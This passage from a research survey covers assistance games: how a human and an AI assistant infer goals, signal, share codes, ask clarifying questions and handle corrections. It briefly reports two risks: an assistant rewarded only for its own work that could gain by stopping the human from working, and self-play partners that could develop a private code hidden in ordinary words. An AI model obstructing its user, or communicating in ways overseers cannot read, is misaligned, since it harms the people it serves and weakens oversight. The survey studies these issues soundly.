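where J* is the lowest possible control cost per step and D is the extra cost that the designer accepts. If D is 10% of J*, the controller can send 0.069 bits per step, so it needs about 63 steps to identify one of 20 targets. If D equals J*, it can send half a bit per step and needs about nine steps.

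The slower message adds about 6.3 J* to the total cost instead of 9 J*. Slowing down further hardly helps, because the added cost cannot fall below about 6.0 J* for a message of this size. This limit does not apply if the controller can push the system in some direction without raising the control cost and the observer can see those movements. The capacity is then infinite, which is the continuous version of a free signal.

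Chen and Gunduz define capacity for messages sent over an unlimited number of steps. In a short task, the controller would have to send less or accept some errors. When both sides see the state through noise, the optimal input no longer separates into a control part and a signal, and Chen and Gunduz can give only a lower bound on the capacity. They also assume the message is unrelated to the task.

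### When only the human knows the target

In *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, Chen and Gündüz (2026) study a case in which the message is the goal of the task. A human and an assistant steer a noisy linear system toward a target that only the human knows. Both see the system's state exactly, and they have no separate communication channel. The penalty depends on the distance from the target and on how hard each of them pushes.

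In this scheme, the human and the assistant both steer toward the assistant's current estimate of the target, and the human adds a signal proportional to the error in that estimate. The assistant subtracts the predictable part of the next state and uses the rest to improve its estimate. The human sees the same states and can work out the new estimate, so the next signal needs to convey only the remaining error. If the signal is *a* times as strong as the noise in every dimension, each step divides the variance of the error by 1 + *a*. With *a* = 1, ten steps reduce the variance by a factor of more than a thousand.

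The assistant learns faster from a stronger signal, but a stronger signal also disturbs the system more. Chen and Gündüz derive conditions for the schedule of signal strengths that minimizes the total cost, and compare the resulting schedule with a simple one that reduces the strength by 12% at each step. The assistant learned faster under the simple schedule, but the total cost was lower under the derived one.

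The simulations covered two four-dimensional systems, with three random targets for each and results averaged over 50 runs. In the first system, the human could push in every direction. When the human steered alone, the cost was typically more than twice that of a pair whose assistant knew the target from the start. With signaling, the cost was close to the informed pair's.

In the second system, the human could push in only two of the four dimensions and needed the assistant's help to reach the target. An assistant with no information steered toward the origin, and the pair stayed far from the target. When the human signaled two dimensions of the target at a time, the pair again performed almost as well as with a fully informed assistant. Here even this simple schedule did nearly as well as one found by a learning algorithm.

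These conditions favored signaling. The targets had a variance of 5 in each dimension, fifty times that of the noise, so the assistant could learn the target after a few steps. The simulations show that the assistant can learn the target from the human's actions, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from deliberate signaling, because the comparison leaves out an assistant that learns from a human who isn't signaling. A human who steers normally toward the target also reveals it, just as the office worker in the paperclip example revealed most of what the assistant needed without trying to teach.

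Chen and Gündüz don't claim their scheme is the best possible. They have the human steer toward the assistant's estimate instead of the true target because this simplifies the mathematics, and they note that it is unclear which choice leads to a lower cost. The scheme also relies on the human seeing exactly what the assistant sees. If each had their own noisy view of the system, the human could no longer calculate the assistant's error. Chen and Gündüz leave that case for future work.

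### Witsenhausen's problem over many rounds

Long codes also help with Witsenhausen's problem, whose exact solution for a single round is still unknown in the usual test case. In *Joint Communication and Control*, Zhao, Oechtering and Le Treust study a version with many rounds. In the two-desk example, a person sets a long series of desks and learns the favorite height for each only when its turn comes. The assistant measures all of them, with some error, before setting the matching desks. Zhao and colleagues describe exactly which combinations of average correction and average mismatch the pair can achieve, using only the probabilities for one typical round.

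A further strategy combines rounding with a code spread over many desks. In the limit of a long series, the assistant recovers every height exactly, so the mismatch disappears. The person still has to make corrections, but can make smaller ones by rounding to more points. Alternating between this strategy and the best linear one, in suitable proportions, does better than linear policies and Witsenhausen's two-point policy, however heavily the designer weights corrections against mismatches.

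The pair can do even better if the person sees the assistant's measurements. If the noise is also low enough, both the average correction and the average mismatch can approach zero. In a single round, however, the person must make larger corrections to reduce the mismatch.

The improvement depends on the code's form as well as its length. If the designer allows only Gaussian quantities, the pair can do no better than alternate between linear policies, even with feedback. The assistant also has to wait for the whole series of measurements, so it cannot use this strategy if it must set each desk before the person moves on to the next.

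## When human and assistant do not share a code

The team-optimal pair of policies depends on the human and the assistant having chosen their policies together before the human observed θ. Someone who opens a new app has made no such agreement with it. Each may then follow a good code, but they may still fail because their codes differ.

### Too many good codes

Suppose a human wants one of 20 dishes and can press one of 20 buttons to signal which, with no penalty for pressing any of them. Every way of giving each dish its own button is a perfect code, and there are 20! of them, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. If the human and the assistant each pick a code at random, the assistant will on average interpret one of the 20 buttons correctly. It will get the right dish 5% of the time, the same as if it ignored the buttons and guessed.

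In the kitchen, a mismatch is worse than not signaling at all. Suppose the human follows the better code, in which the onion means soup, and the assistant follows the same code with probability q. Their expected reward is

4.6q + 0.6(1 − q).

A pair that never signals earns 3.4, so the code is worth using only if q is above 70%.

Members can sometimes use the rewards to settle on the same code. The better kitchen code is worth 4.6 and the other 4.4, so two members who both work through the whole game should choose the first. But the ranking reverses when soup is the less common dish. If the human thinks soup has a 55% chance and the assistant thinks it has a 45% chance, they choose different codes, and the assistant prepares for the wrong dish every evening.

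Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a human and an assistant can also settle on a code through what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Two people who have to meet but cannot talk might both choose noon, because it stands out. In an assistance game, the way the human would act alone stands out, and this singled out one code in the block-building game. The human and the assistant still need to have the same picture of a person acting alone and to reason the same number of steps beyond it.

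### Do people teach when someone is watching?

An assistant can expect informative actions only if people actually take them. In 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people who were doing a task with people who were showing it to someone else. (The first author is the cognitive scientist Mark Ho, not the control theorist Y. C. Ho.)

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a small grid with three possible goals. The "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. The "show" group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after watching the moves without knowing the goal. Two routes to the upper right goal were equally short, but the one that went right first also looked like a route to the lower right goal. The show group more often chose the route that revealed the goal early. For the two goals where the route mattered, they chose the more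 revealing route in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the do group. The effect is strong given that the last step reveals the goal anyway.

For the third goal, the researchers' model predicted no difference between the groups, but the show group changed direction more than once in an average of 0.83 of three trials, compared with 0.26 in the do group. Ho and colleagues suggest that people swerved so that they could then be seen heading straight for the goal. An assistant built on the model would not have interpreted the swerves that way.

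The second experiment, with 58 people, tested whether showing helps a learner act in new situations. Each of the grid's three tile colors was either safe or lost the player two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. The do group took efficient routes. People in the show group, who knew that someone else would use what they learned on a different grid, made detours across several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when plain ones were available, and walked in loops between safe tiles. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are simply doing the task. It learned the rewards more accurately from the show group's routes, so even an assistant that interprets behavior literally benefits when a human teaches.

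In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) developed this work into a general theory. They distinguish instrumental planning, which aims to change the world, from belief-directed planning, which aims to change what an observer thinks. A father who shows his daughter how to tie her shoes is doing both, since he wants the shoes tied and wants her to learn. The daughter can read his movements literally, as the way to tie a shoe, or pragmatically, taking a pause or an exaggerated loop as a sign of which steps matter. The theory also covers an observer who does not know whether the other person is trying to show anything and must infer that along with the message.

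The learners in the 2016 experiments were supposedly other people, and users may treat software differently. A small pilot by Malik and colleagues is closer to the case of a human and an AI assistant. Twelve people, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one literal. Each team had two steps to make a dish from a list of two to five recipes. The pragmatic robot was only marginally more successful overall (p = 0.08), but it was clearly better with five recipes, and ten of the twelve people preferred it. The experimenters had told everyone which robot was designed to expect teaching, so the pairs started with some agreement. Even so, many participants said they behaved much the same with both robots. One said she always picked ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

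Demonstrations may have an advantage over verbal explanations when teacher and learner perceive different things. In a cooperative teaching game, *Show or Tell?* found that this mismatch harmed verbal explanations more than it harmed demonstrations, though demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

### Two ways to misread a human

An assistant that doesn't know whether the human is teaching can take a pedagogic human's actions literally, or treat a literal human's every action as a lesson. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask which mistake is worse.

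They give the example of a person who may always use the pavement but may or may not be allowed on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to use either surface, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The assistant starts with a 50% probability that grass is forbidden, then sees the person on the pavement. A literal assistant raises that probability to two thirds, while a pragmatic assistant becomes certain. The literal assistant is therefore less confident than it could be if the human is pedagogic, and the pragmatic assistant may be certain of something false if the human is literal.

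Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the better one to make. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic human, A₀ and A₁ the literal and pragmatic assistant, and J the expected reward. Then in every game with a shared reward,

J(H₁, A₁) ≥ J(H₁, A₀) ≥ J(H₀, A₀) ≥ J(H₀, A₁).

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic assistant is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human. The second holds because teaching is meant to help the literal assistant, so a pedagogic human does at least as well with that assistant as a literal human does. The third holds because the literal assistant is the best response to a literal human.

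The block game, in which the human places the third block and the assistant places the fourth, illustrates the ranking. If the assistant initially gives the wide shape a probability of 20%, and that probability is correct, the average rewards are as follows.

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |

When a literal human wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side, the pragmatic assistant takes this as a request for the wide shape, places its own block wrongly and loses reward. If a fraction f of people are pedagogic, its average reward is 1.2 + 0.8f, so it beats the literal assistant when f is above one half. The theorem establishes which mismatch is worse, but the choice between the two assistants also depends on how common each kind of human is.

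### Why the literal assistant did well with teachers

Milli and Dragan then tested both assistants on the routes that people had taken in the colored-tile experiment. Each assistant had to pick the correct reward function out of eight. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant was significantly less accurate with the do group than the literal assistant was with the show group. The theorem also implies that the pragmatic assistant should do at least as well as the literal one with the show group. The literal assistant was slightly more accurate with that group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

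The pragmatic assistant did better than the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was how real people differed from the model. Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the show group were not really teaching. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the do group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the show group. When the researchers simulated a population in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed.

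This explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic assistant with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that literal interpretation is less sensitive to these departures. The swerving in the 2016 experiment is an example of behavior the model did not predict.

A better model of how people teach may not help the assistant infer what they want. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic assistant a model that mixed literal and pedagogic choices. The model predicted people's actions much more accurately, but the assistant's inferences did not improve. Milli and Dragan also show by example that better predictions can go with worse inferences. Suppose three people want soup, and two of them pick up an onion and one a tomato. Six others want salad, and two of them pick up a tomato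 and four a cucumber. One model gives every choice its actual frequency. A second model wrongly swaps the frequencies of tomato and cucumber for salad. An assistant that starts out thinking both dishes equally likely gives the nine correct dishes a joint probability of 0.125 with the first model and 0.148 with the second.

The second model does better because it leans toward salad after a tomato, and two of the three tomatoes came from people who wanted salad. This helps only because the assistant's prior is wrong and doesn't reflect that salad is twice as common as soup. With the right prior, the accurate model scores 0.148 and the other 0.128. Correcting one of an assistant's assumptions can therefore make it perform worse while another is still wrong.

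### What the simulated cooks measured

The averaged results of the simulations by Malik and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. With three ingredients and four recipes, teams with a pedagogic human made the correct dish more than 90% of the time, even when the human sometimes chose badly. Teams with a literal human succeeded about 70% of the time, or about 40% if that human also sometimes chose badly. These figures average over four assistants, each built to expect a different kind of human, and are less informative than the separate results for each assistant.

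| Simulated human | Assistant expects a pedagogic human | Assistant expects a noisy pedagogic human | Assistant expects a literal human | Assistant expects a noisy literal human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Success depends mostly on which human the assistant is paired with. When the human teaches, an assistant that expects an error-free literal human does as well as a pragmatic one. Averaged over the four humans, their success rates are 76% and 77%. The comparison of 90% with 70% and 40% therefore measures how much the human's teaching helps, and is weak evidence about how the assistant should interpret people. On that question, the simulations are consistent with Milli and Dragan's results. Small differences in the table are probably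 due to chance, because the assistant that expects a literal human should do at least as well as any other when paired with a literal human, yet it succeeded 70% of the time and another assistant 74%.

The simulated teachers also knew a code that worked with these assistants. A real person has to discover that code, and the people in Milli and Dragan's data often behaved in ways that neither model predicted.

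### Reward on average, or control over the outcome

In their 2026 paper, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer Milli and Dragan with a different criterion. They argue that pragmatic interpretation makes the assistant more responsive to what the human does, and so gives the human more control over the result, no matter how accurate the assistant's model of the human is.

In the block game with a 20% prior on the wide shape, the pragmatic assistant gives more control to people who have learned how it behaves, because only it lets them obtain either shape. But the literal assistant is safer on average for people who don't know the code. A literal human averages 1.6 with the literal assistant and only 1.2 with the pragmatic one.

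The three papers measure different things. Milli and Dragan measure how often an assistant infers the right reward from routes that real people took once, without feedback from the assistant. Malik and colleagues mostly measure how often a simulated team completes a dish. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a suitable action exists for every goal, and check this by calculation in the block game. None of the three papers tests whether people find the suitable action after some practice, though the case for pragmatic assistants depends heavily on that.

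### A good learner can be a poor teammate

The code can matter even more when the human is still finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown average rewards. This is called a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines, and each option is an arm. In each round, the human suggests an arm, and the assistant pulls that arm or another. Only the human sees the reward, so the assistant has to infer the rewards from the suggestions.

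In the win-stay-lose-shift strategy, a human suggests the same arm again after a reward of 1 and switches to a random other arm after a reward of 0. This is a poor strategy for someone playing alone, because even the best arm sometimes gives a reward of 0 and the player then abandons it. A fixed share of all pulls therefore goes to worse arms, however long the game lasts. But the strategy is a perfect code for an assistant that knows it, because each repeat or switch reveals whether the last reward was 1 or 0. The assistant can then follow an optimal strategy for choosing arms. Chan and colleagues prove that this pair can do as well as an ideal player who sees the rewards directly.

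Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated humans with four arms and 50 rounds. A trained assistant raised the win-stay-lose-shift human's total reward by 3.75 and brought regret down to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy they tried. For a human who followed the Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy, assistance lowered reward by 0.71, which they attribute to imperfect training of the assistant. Assistance added only 0.60 for Thompson sampling, in which the human picks each arm with the probability that it is the best. This strategy works well for a lone player, but its random choices hide what the human has learned. Across twelve strategies, the more the first five suggestions revealed about the best arm, the lower the regret with assistance, with a correlation of −0.82.

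These gains depend on matching the assistant to the human's strategy. An assistant trained with humans who already knew what they liked left the win-stay-lose-shift human 1.97 worse off than playing alone. An assistant trained with humans who usually suggest the arm with the best average so far helped all four of the weaker learners. Three of them used strategies it had not trained with, and it helped those three less than assistants trained for their strategies did.

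In this setup, a bad suggestion doesn't directly reduce the reward, because the assistant can overrule it. When the human and the assistant take turns instead, each of the human's choices affects the reward directly as well as signaling to the assistant. Chan and colleagues found that win-stay-lose-shift is then much less appealing. They also note that they used simple strategies in place of real people, and that a designer would have to discover how people learn.

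### Learning a code by playing

If the human and the assistant play many rounds, they may be able to develop a code as they go. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for this. The pair plays T one-round games in a row, and the preferences can change in any way from one game to the next, as long as they do not depend on the pair's earlier play.

Success is measured by assistance regret,

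α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward earned),

where the best fixed pair is the one that would have done best over all T rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set α to 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, the largest share that a fast algorithm can guarantee. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward eventually reaches at least that share of the best pair's.

At the start of each round, the human uses all the preferences so far to plan a good pair of policies, one for each member, and then follows the human's policy. The assistant doesn't know the plan. It runs a separate learning procedure for each human action and gradually learns which response to that action earns the most. Whenever the plan changes, the same action may mean something else, and the assistant has to learn again.

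This leads to a bound with three parts:

regret ≤ R_plan + R_track(S) + δT.

R_plan is the regret the pair would have if the assistant always knew the current plan. With probability at least 1 − δ, the plan changes at most S times, and R_track(S) is the regret added while the assistant catches up with up to S changes. The last term covers the unlikely case in which the plan changes more often, and it is negligible when δ is small. To keep the bound small, the human should change plans rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly.

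To keep the plan stable, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use an optimization method that seldom moves, and they reuse the same random draw in every round when they turn its output into definite policies. Otherwise chance alone would keep changing the code. The number of changes then grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The assistant's catching-up loss grows like √(T × S), and with S near √T, this is

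√(T × √T) = T^(3/4).

R_plan grows only like √T, so the total grows like T^(3/4). The average loss per round shrinks only like 1/T^(1/4), so the pair must play sixteen times as many rounds to halve it.

The pair can learn faster if both members know in advance a mapping from strings of human actions to assistant policies. When the plan changes, the human uses a few rounds to spell out the assistant's new policy, and the assistant adopts it without experimenting. In the larger kitchen, with 10 first moves and 10 preparations, a string of ten first moves can name any of the 10¹⁰ assistant policies. The regret then grows like √T, again up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. Halving the average loss takes only four times as many rounds. But the mapping is itself a shared code, which is what the pair lacked. It is an open question whether a pair can reach the √T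 rate without one.

The theorem requires much less of the assistant than of the human. The assistant can use any algorithm that adapts to changes at the standard rate, and it needs to know only its own actions and the reward after each round. Seeing that reward is an advantage, because the assistant in a standard assistance game has to judge its success from the human's actions. The human has to run a specified optimization procedure and follow its plan even while the assistant is still misreading it. The theorem therefore shows that a code is learnable in principle, but it doesn't predict what happens when the same assistant works with an ordinary person, who gets impatient or changes signals after a misunderstanding.

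### When preferences react to the code

The guarantee also fails if preferences depend on how the pair has been playing. Suppose the assistant has to name the human's preference, there are N preferences, at least three, and the human has N − 1 actions that do not affect the reward. An adversary sees the whole history before choosing each new preference. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that every pair of learning algorithms then has a regret of at least

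((N − 2) / 2N) × T

compared with the full reward of the best fixed pair.

This happens because the members cannot coordinate their random choices. For the pair to convey a preference more than half the time, some human action must make the assistant name that preference with a probability above one half. No single action can do this for two preferences. Because there is one fewer action than there are preferences, the pair conveys some preference at most half the time, and the adversary picks that one. The best fixed pair in hindsight fails only on the rarest preference, so it is right in at least (N − 1)/N of the rounds. With 20 preferences, the learners' success rate is at least 45 percentage points below that pair's, however long they play. The argument rules out reaching 63.2% of the best pair's reward when there are five or more preferences, but not when there are only three or four.

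Although real users are not adversaries, their preferences can change in response to an assistant, for instance when someone tires of the dishes it handles well. The guarantee for preferences fixed in advance doesn't cover preferences that change this way.

### Avoiding arbitrary codes

Designers can also try to build agents that don't rely on a code nobody could guess. In 2021, Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues proposed one such method, off-belief learning. During training, an agent interprets its partners' past actions as though a fixed reference policy had produced them, but plans for a future in which everyone uses the policy it is learning. If the reference policy acts at random, the agent can't infer from a past action why the partner chose it. The agent can then use only what it observes directly, and training can't attach an arbitrary meaning to an action.

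Researchers tested off-belief learning on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The rules require a hint such as "these cards are red" to be true. Experienced groups add private conventions, so the same hint might also mean "play this one now". Agents that train together in the usual way also develop such conventions, and often fail with partners from another training run. Agents trained separately with off-belief learning played together almost as well as they did with their own training partners.

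The method can also build up meaning in stages, by using the policy from one round of training as the reference policy for the next. If the first reference policy is a literal human, the first round produces a literal assistant and a human who teaches it, and the second produces a pragmatic assistant. The same reasoning singles out one code in the block game. Two agents trained separately arrive at the same code if they share a starting point and stop after the same number of rounds.

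In the kitchen, off-belief learning with a random reference policy produces an assistant that always heats stock and a human who always starts with the onion, and together they earn 3.4. The same assistant earns 3.0 with a human who follows the better code and 2.8 with one who follows the other code. An assistant that relies on a code can earn 4.6 with a human who shares it, but as little as 0.4 with one who doesn't.

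## What this implies for systems that learn preferences

Some alternatives to off-belief learning keep more of the information in the human's actions. Each makes the assistance game easier in one respect but has a drawback. Researchers have tried some with people and others only with simulated users, and a few have only theoretical support.

### Treating the human as part of the environment

The simplest option is to fix a model of the human before training the assistant. The model specifies how a person with each preference acts, and the designer looks for the assistant's best response to it. The human's policy then no longer depends on the assistant's, so the problem becomes a POMDP with a single decision maker.

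Rohin Shah and colleagues used this reduction in 2020 to compare assistance with reward learning. In reward learning, an algorithm first estimates the reward function from human feedback, and a separate stage acts on the estimate. In assistance, one policy does both, so the assistant can start work before it knows everything and ask when the answer matters. An assistant baking a pie while its owner is busy can make the dough, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling later.

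A fixed model of the human can also lead the assistant to ignore signals. Suppose recordings show that people start with the onion on 90% of soup evenings and 95% of salad evenings, and with the tomato otherwise. If 60% of evenings are soup evenings, seeing a tomato raises the probability of soup to 75%. The assistant's best response to these habits is to heat stock whatever the human does. A human who later tries a tomato to ask for salad gets soup, and the pair keeps earning 3.4 instead of the 4.6 it could earn with a code.

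If users adapt perfectly to a fixed assistant, the shared reward cannot fall, because they could always keep their old habits. It can fall if they misjudge how the assistant will respond, or if the designer later retrains it on their new behavior but still interprets that behavior using the old model of how users behave.

### AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games mostly had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰. The human and the assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The preference parameter θ is the plan of the house, which only the human sees. Each time either of them correctly places or breaks a block, they earn 1 point, and each mistake loses 1. The plans came from houses that people had built,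 and the researchers held some out for testing.

To model the human, the researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of which included help from an experienced player. Models trained only to maximize reward built too fast to imitate these people well, finishing at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while the people finished 42%. Models trained to copy the recordings predicted single actions well, but their small errors added up, and after 20 minutes the best had finished 71%, compared with 95% for people. The researchers chose a method called piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but stays close to what the copying model would do. It had finished 44% after five minutes and 91% after 20.

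Even when the human's strategy was fixed, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO failed to produce a useful assistant. Most of the assistant's early blocks were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version built 7% of the house. In some versions, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which they warn could be dangerous because the assistant may gain by stopping the human from working and doing the work itself.

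AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. During training, a tree search uses these predictions to simulate the results of different actions. Paired with the same simulated human as PPO, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared it with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One predicts what the human would do next, as code-completion tools do, and acts when it is confident. The other starts from that model and learns to imitate the experienced helper. These are the results with the piKL human.

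| Assistant | House finished | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate an assistant's responses and training favors the ones they rate highly. More than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and a rater can hardly tell whether one step to the left was helpful. The results therefore show an advantage over imitation in this game, but provide little evidence about RLHF.

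The researchers also ran a study with 16 people. Each built the same house five times, the first time for practice. In the other four builds, which came in random order, they worked alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They weren't told which helper they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed similar ones.

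A model built from five people produced an assistant that helped sixteen others, which is good evidence that a fixed human model can work. But each participant built only one house with the assistant, so the study doesn't test what happens once users learn how it behaves and begin to exploit that.

### Which human to copy

For language-model assistants, the fixed human is often another language model prompted to play a user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, and 283 people compared the results on writing tasks. The assistant trained with a role-playing model beat the original 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable gain. The one trained with a model of real users' messages won 58.1% of the time.

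The designer would not have noticed the failure by testing with the training partner. Training raised the first assistant's score with that partner from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but the assistant scored only 72.9 with the more realistic user. The assistant trained with realistic messages scored 82.5 with that same user. Larger role-playing models didn't help, presumably because they write more fluently without behaving more like people. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) likewise found that assistants perform worse with user models trained on real conversations than with prompted ones.

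Suh and colleagues caution that a simulated user has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant. Their realistic user model learned from people talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and people may write differently to another system. The assistant trained with it kept its lead when they tested it with a second user model, which had learned from later conversations with other assistants. A designer could keep collecting new conversations and refitting the user model. But each round of this improves only one policy at a time, so the process can stall at a pair of user and assistant policies that is far from the best.

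### Letting the assistant ask

For language-model assistants, a separate channel usually means clarifying questions, which take up the user's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game with a fixed user model. Its assistant, REVOIR, asks a question only if the expected reward after hearing the answer, minus a penalty for the exchange, is higher than the value of acting now.

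In the kitchen example, before the human has touched a vegetable, heating stock has an expected reward of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and a certain answer would raise that to 4. The assistant should therefore ask if the question reduces the reward by less than 1.6. But if the human can correct a wrong preparation in time, and each question or correction subtracts 0.5, acting first is worth 3.8 and asking first is worth 3.5, because only 40% of evenings need a correction. An assistant that asks until its uncertainty falls below some threshold would miss this difference, and it might also ask about things that have no effect on dinner.

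REVOIR uses a language model to propose several readings of a request, score how well each fits the conversation, and simulate the answers a user might give. One test used a household benchmark in which simulated users have hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for the kinds of user in the examples and 56% for new kinds. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked satisfied only about half, so asking more is not enough if the questions are wrong or the assistant uses the answers badly.

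General reasoning models did not make this trade-off well by themselves. In a second test, with ambiguous factual questions, they asked for less clarification at higher reasoning effort. All the users in these experiments were simulated. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call testing with real users an important next step.

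Training with a poor simulated user can also make an assistant worse at asking clarifying questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a method that rewards a question for how much the answer helps, so a wrong answer makes a good question look useless. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, a simulated user with 7 billion parameters answered in line with its hidden intent every time, while one with 3 billion did so once. The assistant trained with the smaller model recognized fewer ambiguous requests.

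*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) has an assistant and a simulated user work together on each query. Like the Hanabi agents, these partners might develop a private code, even one made of ordinary words. Designers could check for this as Suh and colleagues did, by testing the assistant with user models not used in its training.

Questions help less when people cannot answer them. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports an audit of a simulated user that replied to every question. With one assistant, 15% of the replies stated no preference and another 5% deflected the question. With the other, the figures were 17% and 15%. The simulated user stated no preference when its written description contained none. A real person may have a preference but be unable to put it into words, or may not have formed one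 yet, like the people in the assistive bandit who learn what they like by trying it. In either case, the assistant still has to learn from what the person chooses.

Even when people can answer, they may not want to. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, analyzed comments from people who had used feeding robots. One robot used sensors on a pair of glasses to detect chewing and speech, and offered the next bite when the person seemed ready. Participants compared this with opening their mouths to request a bite and with getting bites at fixed intervals. One said that the sensors required "the least amount of thinking". Another had to watch the robot because it sometimes failed to detect their chewing. These are a few comments from a study of 17 people, only two of whom had motor impairments, but they suggest that explicit signals are worth the effort mainly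 where the assistant often misreads natural behavior.

### Teaching first and working later

The human could also teach the assistant in a separate session before the real work begins. The human's actions in that session only have to teach, so the human doesn't have to balance making a good dinner against sending a clear signal.

If the dish changes every evening, the practice session should teach the code. In the kitchen example, the better code gains 1.2 per evening, so five evenings make up for a practice session that loses 6. This calculation is theoretical, and the experimental support for it is indirect. In the 2016 navigation experiment, demonstrations designed to teach greatly reduced the assistant's later losses. People also change their routes when their task is to demonstrate rather than just perform.

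The human has to decide what to teach before knowing what the assistant will find difficult. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, point out that designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training, when the human is most uncertain about what would help. Letting the assistant choose the questions reduces this problem. In the household test, REVOIR satisfied more preferences than its competitors, even though it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking and they could ask along the way.

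People may also keep teaching after the AI has stopped learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each. Some participants knew that their responses would train an AI to make proposals, and they changed their behavior to teach it to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from the training. They kept the changed behavior when they returned for another session, even though they were told that this session would not train any AI. Designers therefore can't assume that users will go back to acting as if alone once they are told that training is over.

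### Making corrections cheap

Buttons such as "undo", "reject" and "not this" let the human send signals that take little effort and need almost no prior agreement. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes how researchers had begun to treat many kinds of behavior as evidence about rewards, including pushing a robot away and switching it off. To interpret any of them, the assistant has to know what else the person could have done. This is easy with an undo button, because the only alternative was to leave the result alone. A push on a robot's arm is harder to interpret, because the person could have pushed in any direction and with any force.

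The drawback is that the assistant learns little from a rejection about what the human does want. With 20 equally likely dishes, an assistant that suggests one at a time will be rejected 9.5 times on average before it gets to the right one. If it instead asked which half of the remaining list contained the dish, it would need only four or five answers. So rejection works best when the assistant's first guess is usually right and the human can reverse a mistake.

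Corrections can replace questions when they are easy to make. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR needed fewer clarifications than the other methods when users could correct answers, counting both questions and corrections. The Minecraft participants' comments about broken blocks also suggest this, and they come from real people.

When corrections are easy to make, silence is also evidence that the assistant chose correctly, but how strong that evidence is depends on how attentive the human is. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure of its choice, and the human never rejects a right one. By Bayes' rule, silence should raise the assistant's confidence to about 98% if the human catches 90% of wrong choices, but only to about 89% if the human catches half. An assistant that overestimates its user's attention will therefore become too confident in uncorrected choices,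 including wrong ones. To avoid this, designers would have to measure how often their own users let errors pass.

### Showing the assistant's current guess

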